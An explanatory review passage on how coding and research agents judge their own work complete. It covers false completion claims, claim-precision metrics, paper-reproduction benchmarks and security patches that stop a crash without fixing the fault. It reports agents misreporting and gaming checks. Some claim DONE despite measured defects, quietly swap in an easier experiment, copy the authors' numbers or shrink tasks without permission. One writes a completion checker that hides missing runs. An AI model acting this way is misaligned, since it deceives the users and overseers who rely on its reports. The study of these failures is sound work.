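# Can language-model agents tell when they have done what was asked?

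## What it means for an agent to judge its own work complete

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, lets it act. The model writes a command or a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next step. The harness also supplies the instructions and tools, and it decides when a run ends, usually because the model has written that the task is complete. People who delegate long tasks rarely follow each step and instead read a final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report often becomes the main account anyone has of what the agent changed. It therefore matters a good deal whether the agent was right to stop.

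### From the first action to the claim

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole loop with a small programming job. The user wants a script that runs when a web application starts. The script must try the application's database once a second, using the address in a configuration variable, print a message when the database responds, and then run the user's command. The agent reads the existing start-up code and writes the script, including its own code to split the address into parts. It now has a complete candidate, which Luo and colleagues define as the earliest state that an outside grader could in principle grade. The agent then tests an address that includes a port number. The database client returns an error saying that no database named "db:5432" exists, because the script used the host and port as the database's name.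 The agent replaces its address-splitting code with an existing library, tests the waiting loop and the user's command, and reports that the task is complete.

Self-verification is the set of checks an agent runs on its own result before it stops. A completion claim is the agent's report at the end that it has finished, which can be a closing sentence, a keyword such as DONE, or a status field that the agent writes to a database.

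If the agent had stopped at the candidate, the user would have had a script with the right name in the right place that tries a database every second and might well work with a simpler address. But the user asked for a script that waits for the database named in the variable. The requested change is that state of the code, with every condition the task attaches to it. The unrepaired script is a weaker substitute, a result that resembles the requested change or passes some check for it but leaves part of the request unmet. One way to tell them apart is to write down a postcondition, a statement about the final state that must be true if the agent made the requested change. Here the postcondition could be that, for any valid address in the variable, the script connects to the database specified in that address before it runs the command. The unrepaired script doesn't meet this condition.

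### How a false completion claim arises

An agent makes a false completion claim when it claims to have finished a task that an independent check finds unfinished. Papers also call this false success, silent failure, silent misses or illusory completion, and differ slightly in what they count. False completion claims can arise in three quite different ways.

Sometimes the agent checks nothing relevant. In one real developer session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request the user wanted updated tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The tests didn't check where the code went, and the user noticed the error only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

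In other cases the agent tests the right thing but against the wrong criterion. Another agent in the same collection had to stop a plugin from hanging at start-up. It ran the plugin alone with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, saw it initialise in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the next try. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) report a clearer case in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long chains of coding requests. An agent building a mail server reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written itself, which violated the published standard in its own workspace. More testing of that kind would not have helped, because a test that an agent writes is based on its own reading of the request and will confirm that reading even if it is wrong.

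Some agents report success even with evidence of failure in front of them. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had agents write code that generates mechanical parts. One part, a bushing, needed a hole 30 mm long. The harness measured the part and returned a length of 15 mm. The agent's final reply noted that the hole was half its required length but still ended in DONE, with a stated confidence of 0.60. Anyone who read the reply would have learned of the defect, so this was not concealment, but a harness that looks only for the keyword would have missed it. Closing messages can also omit the failure. In the customer-service cases in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), some closing messages claim a refund or a booking that the record of the agent's actions contradicts.

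The reasons an agent wrongly judges its work complete can overlap. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent whose own type checker flagged 11 methods, which the agent then judged acceptable. This could be a known failure or a wrong criterion adopted late. Distinguishing the reasons is still useful because the remedies differ. If the agent ran no relevant check, the harness can require one. If the criterion was wrong, the correction probably has to come from outside, through tests that the agent did not write or through independent review, meaning a separate model call that starts in a fresh context and did not do the work. If the agent's reply already mentions the defect, the harness can reject the claim that the work is complete without another test.

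### Three percentages for the same thirty errors

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. To learn how many it finished, researchers need a reference check, which is a test, measurement or audit that the agent does not control and whose result they treat as the truth. The reference check shows that 60 tasks are done and 40 are not. The agent claims to have completed all 60 of the finished tasks and 30 of the 40 unfinished ones.

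| | Agent claims completion | Agent makes no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Not done | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

There are 30 false claims, and studies express them in different ways.

- Claim precision is the share of completion claims that the reference check confirms, Pr(done | claim). Here it is 60/90, or 67%. It matters most to a user who has just read "done" and knows nothing else.
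- The share of failures claimed as done is Pr(claim | not done), here 30/40, or 75%. It describes how the agent behaves once it has failed.
- The share of all attempts that end in a false claim is Pr(claim and not done), here 30/100, or 30%. Someone who runs the agent at volume would plan for this number.

A careless summary could therefore describe one and the same agent as wrong about its work 33%, 75% or 30% of the time.

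Some of these measures can also change while others stay the same. If the agent becomes more capable, finishing 80 tasks and failing 20, and claims all 80 and 15 of the 20 as done, the share of failures claimed as done is still 75%. But claim precision has risen to 80/95, or 84%, and false claims have fallen to 15% of attempts, because the agent fails less often, even though it is no better at recognising its failures. Claim precision therefore means little without the success rate. An agent that claims every task as done has a claim precision equal to its success rate, and its claims give no information about which tasks it completed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar case from an analysis by Mehta, in which one model submitted an answer in every trial and an external check found that it had resolved 44% of the tasks.

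In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed. The benchmark's verifier failed 57% of all steps with such a report, so claim precision was 43%. The 52% and 57% figures are easy to confuse because they count the same steps, the first as a share of failures and the second as a share of completion claims. Steps with a clean completion report failed only 8 percentage points less often than steps overall, 65% of which failed.

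Some studies also count only certain false claims of completion. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave agents a single attempt at each of 156 parts, with no measurements to look at, the agents claimed completion on 153. Only 64.1% of those claims were correct, which leaves 55 false claims, or about 35% of attempts. The paper's headline silent-failure rate for the same attempts is 14.1%, or 22 parts, because it excludes claims on parts whose code never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues consider those failures obvious and easy to catch. Among the 120 claimed parts that were valid solids, the silent-failure rate is 18.3%.

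Other studies change the unit or the moment of measurement:

- Advani divides failed runs into "false success", where the agent asserts completion, and "honest failure", where it admits that it did not finish, with a remainder too ambiguous to place. The resulting rates are shares of failures, and successful runs do not enter them.
- Yang and colleagues count reports. Of 435 work reports from real sessions, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That is not a rate of unfinished tasks, because a report can misdescribe finished work. One agent in their collection of disputed reports created four to-do files as intended and then announced 14 pending items where there were ten.
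- Luo and colleagues measure at the first complete candidate, before any repair. Their error detection rate is the share of incorrect candidates in which the agent's own checks expose a defect, and their error-signal precision is the share of such alarms that are justified. The correct pass rate is the share of correct candidates that the agent's checks clear. Verification pass reliability, the share of cleared candidates that really are correct, looks like claim precision, but the agent can still repair or spoil the work before it makes its final claim.

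### When the reference check is wrong

All of these rates are calculated as if the reference check were always right, but reference checks make mistakes. A check that is too narrow passes work that leaves part of the request unmet, so an agent's false claim of completion is counted as a success. Rodrigues and colleagues found this problem in their own grader. One agent had produced a plate with four holes that went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material, and only a later check of hole depth caught the error. After they tightened the grader and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail, 17 of them silent failures, and none changed from fail to pass.

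A check that is too strict, or that enforces something the request never said, has the opposite effect and makes an agent's true claim of success look false. The same benchmark includes an L-shaped bracket whose written specification allows a base depth of either 40 mm or 48 mm. The grader took one reading and a mechanical engineer who scored the parts blind took the other, so an agent could follow the text and still count as silently wrong. Zeng and colleagues use the term instruction–verifier mismatch for a verifier that checks behaviour the instruction does not specify, or rejects solutions the instruction permits. The problem is common. They cite the annotation work behind SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of a benchmark built from real software issues. Annotators flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid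 solutions.

A fully mechanical check removes opinion from grading, but it is still narrow. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used a program that tests simple properties of a text, such as whether it contains a required word. An edit that inserted a required name into a limerick passed this check. The model that had written the limerick rejected the edit because it broke the rhyme scheme, which seems defensible.

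Using another language model as the grader reintroduces judgement and adds a new source of error. Advani tested five such graders on customer-service transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. The graders tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A study that uses a model grader as its reference check may therefore miss the most convincing false claims.

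### Earlier research on self-correction

Before agents were common, researchers asked whether a model could review its own answer and correct its mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined intrinsic self-correction as revision without outside feedback and found that it usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two; GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a commonsense test after one round. Accuracy rose only when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) concluded that the difficulty was in finding errors, since models could correct an error when told where it was. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually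 Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no study that showed successful correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on a few unusually favourable tasks, but found that correction worked well with reliable external feedback such as the output of executed code. Later results are more mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery from inserted errors in every model it tested, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved accuracy, though only to a limited extent for models already trained to reason at length. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside, and adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer partly restores the ability. More capable models may not be better at correcting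 their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper.

Agents are better placed than the models in those early experiments because they can run the code, open the file or query the database. Kamoi and colleagues found that this kind of external feedback works, and agents nearly always check their work in Luo and colleagues' terminal tasks. But the agent still chooses what to run and decides which result would count as a failure. The plugin's measured startup time of 19 milliseconds, for example, was accurate but was not what the user had asked about.

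## Paper reproduction: agents that run a different experiment

An agent reproducing a published result must first choose which experiment to run. Machine-learning papers usually report results for several variants of a method, on several datasets and at several sizes. The agent can choose the wrong experiment, run and measure it correctly, and get a genuine result that isn't the one requested. Because nothing crashes, ordinary software checks are unlikely to catch the mistake.

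*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving four agents the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, for 400 runs in all. The agents ran on the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2.

### One result per paper, fixed in advance

Before any agent started, the researchers chose one target result for each paper. They recorded the metric, the value, the data, the experimental configuration and the margin a run must meet. They chose the configuration that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a test set of satellite images. For 62 papers the target is a single value, and the agent must land within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the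 value if the paper gives none. For most of the others the agent must beat a named baseline (21 papers) or clear a threshold (14).

The papers fall into three tiers according to what their authors released:

- Run (34 papers): code, data and trained weights, so the agent only has to run them.
- Retrain (33 papers): code and data but no weights, so the agent must first train the model.
- Reimplement (33 papers): no code, so the agent must write the method from the paper's description.

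Each paper also has a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The agent sees the target metric and value but not the configuration, and has to work out from the paper which experiment produces that value. It may therefore sometimes run the wrong experiment by mistake, because it misread the paper.

Across all 400 runs, the agents reproduced 73 results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, reproducing 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 12% of the Reimplement papers. Muse Spark did slightly better on the Reimplement papers, at 15%. Compute was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget.

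### Tracing each number to the run that produced it

The agent ends every run with a structured report that lists what it ran, what it measured and which files support each value. The agent also chooses one of four verdicts: reproduced, partial, not reproduced or could not run. The auditor, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 5), treats the report's claims as unverified. It traces each reported number to the command that produced it and compares the method, data and scale of that run with the fixed configuration. If the logs are not enough to answer a question, the auditor writes a script to recompute the metric from the saved outputs, but it never reruns the experiment.

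The auditor then gives a score from 0 to 10, and a short program converts it into a verdict: 8 or more is reproduced, and 6 or 7 is partial. The program lowers the score to 0 if the auditor flags a serious breach, such as a number copied from the paper or a different quantity reported in place of the target. It lowers the score to 1 if the auditor awards 6 or more but also notes that it found no evidence of the code running. These precautions seem sensible, because the agent can write to the folder that holds the harness's command log, and the benchmark has no check that would detect an edit.

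### Choosing the easier method

One of the Reimplement papers is about circuits in language models, which are small sets of internal components that account for a behaviour. It reports results for more than one method of finding circuits, and the benchmark had fixed which one to reproduce. At round 6, before writing any code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different method, called EAP, because it showed the largest gap in the paper's results and was the "cleanest to implement", needing a single pass through the model and no iterative search. No code had been released for either method, so the agent would have had to write either one from scratch. It implemented EAP, measured it and reported that number. It never measured the method the benchmark had fixed, although that experiment was estimated to need 24 GPU-hours of a 32-hour budget.

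The agent's other reason for choosing this method was that it had the largest reported gap. The claim to be reproduced was only that one variant scores higher than another, so the method with the largest gap was also the most likely to confirm it. The run would fail a postcondition that named the method, but it could pass one that checked only the sign of the difference, much as a bad patch can pass a narrow test.

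Salunkhe and colleagues define scope substitution as running a different experiment from the one the fixed claim is about. Their charts label it "Wrong experiment". Typically, the transcript shows the agent naming the fixed experiment but choosing another in the same round, then getting a result from the substitute. A language model that read the transcripts and gave each run a single label identified scope substitution as the main failure in 46 of the 400 runs.

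Not all 46 were deliberate. In one, Qwen3.6-27B had to measure a solver's optimality gap, the distance between its solutions and the best possible ones, with one option switched off. The released script treats the word "False" as true, so the option stays on no matter what the user types. The agent found this bug at round 35. At round 36 it wrote that it was running with the option off, and at round 42 it reported the result as reproduced, with a gap of 2.86% against a target of 3.25%. The auditor scored the reproduction as partial.

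In another case, the error is probably in the benchmark. The target was an object detector's accuracy, 46.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the detector's released weights. When the scoring program ran out of memory, the agent wrote a version that works in chunks, showed that it agreed exactly with the standard scorer on 3,000 images, and obtained 46.3%. The auditor marked the run as not reproduced because the fixed configuration described training the detector for 24 epochs, or passes through the data. But this was a Run paper, and the agent never saw the configuration. The benchmark's own estimate for the experiment was 0.64 GPU-hours, less than the 1.1 the agent used for scoring alone, so it can hardly include training. The reference check therefore looks too strict here, and there may be similar cases among the 46.

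### Unchecked rebuilds and wrong files

In two other common failures, the agent also produces a real number, but for something other than the target. The table compares the two agents with the lowest average audit scores (MiniMax and Qwen) to the two with the highest (DeepSeek and Muse Spark).

| Label | What the agent did | All runs | Two weaker agents | Two stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
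| Reimplemented but did not check the result | Wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part against an outside reference | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Wrong experiment | Ran a different experiment from the fixed one | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Wrong artifact measured | Used a different set of weights, dataset, data split or scale | 38 | 17 | 21 |

Together these account for 147 of the 400 runs. In another 76 the agent ran the right experiment and missed the margin.

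When an agent rebuilding a paper's method ignores a result it could have checked its work against, that result is usually in the paper itself, most often as the baseline in the same table as the target. One MiniMax run rebuilt such a baseline and got 54.2%, where the paper reports 61.4%. The agent printed both numbers, kept building on its faulty version and finished 25 points short of the target. Since it had both numbers in its output, this is closer to ignoring a failed check than to skipping one.

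The stronger agents made this mistake less than half as often as the weaker ones, but they measured the wrong file slightly more often, perhaps because a wrong set of weights loads and runs just as smoothly as the right one. The released materials are also partly at fault. For seven papers, the model description or configuration file gives a setting that differs from the paper. The auditor makes mistakes too. One of its 73 confirmed reproductions carries the label "Wrong artifact measured", because the value that passed came from a sibling set of weights.

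Outright copying was rare. In nine runs, the agent's main failure was reporting a passing number from the authors' files instead of its own failing one.

### What the agents claimed

Salunkhe and colleagues could read the agent's own verdict in 359 runs. The agent claimed a reproduction in 128 of these, while the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions across all runs. The paper doesn't pair each claim with its audit, so these totals give only an upper limit on claim precision. At most 73 of the 128 claims (57%) were correct.

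| Agent | Claimed | Confirmed | Most claims that could be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 | 36 |
| All | 128 | 73 | 65 |

By the auditor's standard, at least 63 of the 128 claims were false, so claim precision was at most 51% overall and at most 23% for MiniMax. True precision could be much lower, because the last column assumes the best possible overlap.

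DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the opposite problem. At least eight of its confirmed reproductions came without a claim of success, because the agent was too cautious or its report was unreadable. A user who discounted every agent's claims by the same amount would misjudge both agents.

MiniMax could also report a shortfall accurately. In one run it reached 39% on a set of arithmetic word problems where the paper reports about 46%. It considered another run, which would have taken 2.1 GPU-hours, but gave up with 31 of its 32 hours left and reported the result as partial. The auditor agreed that the result was partial.

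### What the successful runs did differently

The agent used the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs and 160 of the 299 labeled failed runs. Part of this difference arises because the Reimplement papers, which account for more than a third of the failures, have no authors' code to run. Agents did small trial runs before the full experiment in 45 of the successes and 148 of the failures, which is only a weak difference.

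The more useful habit of successful agents, when they had to rebuild a method, was to check the rebuilt part against a number in the paper being reproduced before devoting compute to it. Salunkhe and colleagues describe this habit but don't give a count. If the agent's copy of the baseline doesn't match the published baseline, something is wrong with the copy, and the agent can find this out with little compute. Unlike a test that the agent writes for itself, the published number also doesn't depend on how the agent read the task.

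Running the authors' code still requires care. One paper proposes a change to how a language model scales its internal signals. A mismatch between upper and lower case in the released code meant that the program never applied the change, so the published command did not test the new method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fault by comparing the release with the code in the paper's supplement. It repaired two lines and, before training, confirmed that the modified model gave different outputs from the ordinary one. This check takes seconds and would have shown that the released code was not applying the change. The run reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.93 against the paper's 25.76, within the margin.

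### How much weight the results can bear

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their rates don't describe the strongest agents available. They also had no human reproductions on the same machines, so they cannot separate the agent's errors from random variation in the 76 runs that narrowly or clearly missed the margin.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Three human graders divided up the 396 runs that started and scored them without seeing the auditor's scores. Against their labels, the auditor's F1 on the "reproduced" verdict was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's confirmations that the humans agreed with and the share of the humans' confirmations that the auditor also made. If the humans confirmed about as many runs as the auditor, which confirmed 73, then roughly 60 runs were confirmed by both. Because only one person graded each run,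 the results don't show how often two human graders would have agreed.

Each agent also attempted each paper only once. A public challenge in summer 2026 gives some idea of how much separate attempts can differ. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers from another machine-learning conference and to publish logbooks of what the agents did, including any simplifications. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

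Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers told their judge not to trust the logbooks' self-assessments and rechecked every claim to have falsified a paper. The rechecks matter because substitution can also lead an agent to declare a sound paper wrong, if the weaker experiment it ran gives a poor result.

### Stronger agents on open research

A related study with a looser task does include Claude and GPT models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged the submission complete.

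Despite this, a model judge found only one of the 135 submissions complete. It failed 114 on research integrity. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. A second team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, and Claude passed 12 where the official judge had passed 6, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the judge.

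Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 submissions by hand. In 21, the agent had reduced the task without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower objective. That is a larger share than the 46 in 400 that Salunkhe and colleagues labelled as scope substitution, but they gave each run only one label, while Lee and colleagues could record several behaviours for one submission.

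Weak self-verification was far more common, at 58 of the 64. In one example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The four missing experiments never ran, and the agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

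### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were misattributed rather than invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They found that 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 traced to the right result and 53 had no proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

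Some of the examples look like clerical errors. One paper reports the baseline's score, 0.9992, as the score of its proposed method. Another reports a standard deviation as the error. A third gives 1.57 as the cost multiplier of a quantum circuit, but the only match for that number is a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

That last example points to a weakness in the 81%. Research agents leave behind thousands of numbers, and an invented value will often match one of them by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this with decoys, made by slightly shifting the last decimal place of a reported number, and 88% of the decoys matched something in the files. An invented number could therefore easily be classed as misattributed. The cases where the true source is a neighbouring baseline or statistic are more convincing than the percentage. They suggest that careless reporting is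 common, but they can't show that invention is rare.

The same result rules out the obvious automatic check. A program that asks only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's output accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter one that also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label each matching entry in the files, E:

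score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that would overlap with almost anything. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every usable decoy (there are normally ten). For instance, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify an encoder result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting.

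Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, human annotators labelled 78 as traceable. But the checker finds only about a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are sound, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence as the annotators recognised 95% of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Of the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

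## Code repair: patches that remove the symptom

When a user reports that a program crashes on a particular input, they want the underlying fault fixed and everything else to keep working. An agent can change the code and check that the crash has stopped. That check often looks decisive, but a patch can pass it without fixing the fault, or while breaking something else.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measures how often this happens. The team at Northwestern University collected 112 historical security bugs from 84 open-source projects in C or C++, Go and Rust. When a project's maintainers fix such a bug, they often add a test of the behaviour they intended. Le and colleagues took those tests from the original fixes, hid them from the agents and used them as the reference check for the agents' patches.

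The grader builds the patched program and runs the crashing input ten times, since some crashes happen only occasionally. It then runs the project's existing tests, and runs them again with the maintainers' new tests added. A bug entered the collection only if the real fix passed every step.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

One of the bugs is in range(), a PHP function that builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []), with an empty array where the second endpoint should be, crashed it.

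The function gives each endpoint a numeric code for its type: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either code is 6 or more, the function checks whether both endpoints are strings. It did this by adding the codes. If the sum was below 12, at least one endpoint was not a string, and the function moved on to its numeric branch. But the codes for a decimal and an array add up to 12 (5 + 7), so the function treated both as strings and read memory that held no string.

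The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct comparison:

- before: start + end < 12
- after: start < 6 or end < 6

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the maintainers' patch beside a different one produced by an automated repair tool. The tool's patch checks each endpoint just before the function reads the memory and throws an error if the endpoint is not a string, but it leaves the faulty sum unchanged.

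Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP's range function is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string. The maintainers' new test calls range(9.9, '0') and expects ten numbers, from 9.9 down to about 0.9. (According to the test's title, this call used to crash too, presumably because PHP gives a one-digit string the same code as an array.) The call returns the ten numbers with the maintainers' patch but an error with the tool's patch. The tool's patch therefore rejects valid input, and checking for the crash and running the existing tests would not have revealed this.

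### A third of the patches that stopped the crash

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs, once each, in the same harness.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Stopped the crash but failed maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
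| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. A third of its crash-stopping patches failed those tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they revealed very few of these failures.

Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. The gap between the two is still large, but it is narrowing. These figures come from Le and colleagues, and they don't support the paper's claim that success on the maintainers' tests improves much more slowly than success at stopping crashes.

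The agents in this comparison had the bug report and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the input that caused the crash. A separate experiment tested Sonnet 4.0 with and without that input. For the 62 Go bugs, where the input is a short, readable program, supplying it raised the number of crashes the agent stopped from 43 to 59, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the input is usually an opaque file, supplying it changed neither number, perhaps because the bug report already included a trace of where the program failed. With one run per condition, the rise of four could be chance. The rise of 16 is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that giving an agent a check it can run mainly improves its results on that check.

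A good patch can fail a maintainer's test. Some of these tests are narrow, and the grading itself can go wrong. In one run, an agent correctly fixed a web framework but also rewrote a test in a file the maintainers had changed. The grader could not insert the maintainers' version and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, so the team's harness restores the affected files before adding the tests.

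A patch can pass the tests and still be poor. Yu and colleagues ran three repair systems on 209 bugs, and more than 40% of the patches that passed the usual checks failed the maintainers' tests. The researchers then compared the patches that passed the maintainers' tests with the developers' own. They judged just over 70% equivalent, while others were needlessly complex or slow.

### A guard at the crash site

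The PHP tool put its check where the program crashed, and agents seem to do this often. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling case in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language.

The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine executes. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into one array, which the virtual machine then reads. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have.

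The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine that the value is an array, which stopped the reported crash. But other routines there read arguments the same way, and a similar assignment still triggers the bad memory read. If the first argument is an array, the new check passes and the program continues with the wrong arguments.

Le and colleagues say that a patch which stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all". That seems too harsh for the PHP patch, which prevents the unsafe read and gives an error message when it rejects a legitimate call. The criticism fits the mruby patch better, because it removed the most visible sign of the fault without fixing it.

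The crash report may lead agents to the wrong part of the code. It lists the functions that were active when the program failed, and 81% of the patches that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the Codex harness changed one of them. In the 92 tasks where the developers made their fix elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a listed function.

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark from 213 C and C++ tasks of this harder kind. They test each patch on several related crashing inputs and on ordinary inputs. On the ordinary inputs, the program must behave as it does with a reference patch that the researchers checked by hand. The three best of 11 agents passed more than 97% of tasks when tested only on the original crashing input. They passed 75% to 82% on the related inputs, and roughly half when ordinary behaviour also counted. Averaged over all the agents, testing only the original input inflated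 the success rate by a factor of 1.83. These figures shouldn't be applied to bugs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that lie outside the crash report.

### What maintainers accept

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study of AI-written patches for ordinary software issues by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches. Maintainers decide which patches a project accepts. The patches came from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and all had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

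The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although METR acknowledges that they could sometimes have guessed. The review also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

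Part of that gap reflects code quality rather than unfinished work. Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or contrary to the project's conventions, even if it did everything the issue asked for. METR charts the split without giving percentages, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more functional rejections than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while with Claude Opus 4 more of the shortfall was purely a matter of code quality. The 24 points are therefore best read as a gap in acceptability, and the share of passing patches that left the issue unresolved is smaller than the rejection rate.

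The five models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents. Each agent also had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas a human contributor normally would. The review was otherwise lenient, since METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

### A repair that fails two tasks later

Some incomplete repairs pass every test that exists at the time. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own, and graded the results with tests the agent could not see.

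In the parse_crontab project, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to make a scheduling class work under Python 3, which lacks some Python 2 names, such as "xrange", used for counting loops. The developer had defined "xrange" once for the whole file, along with a list of accepted number types called "_number_types". The agent rewrote the individual lines that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one.

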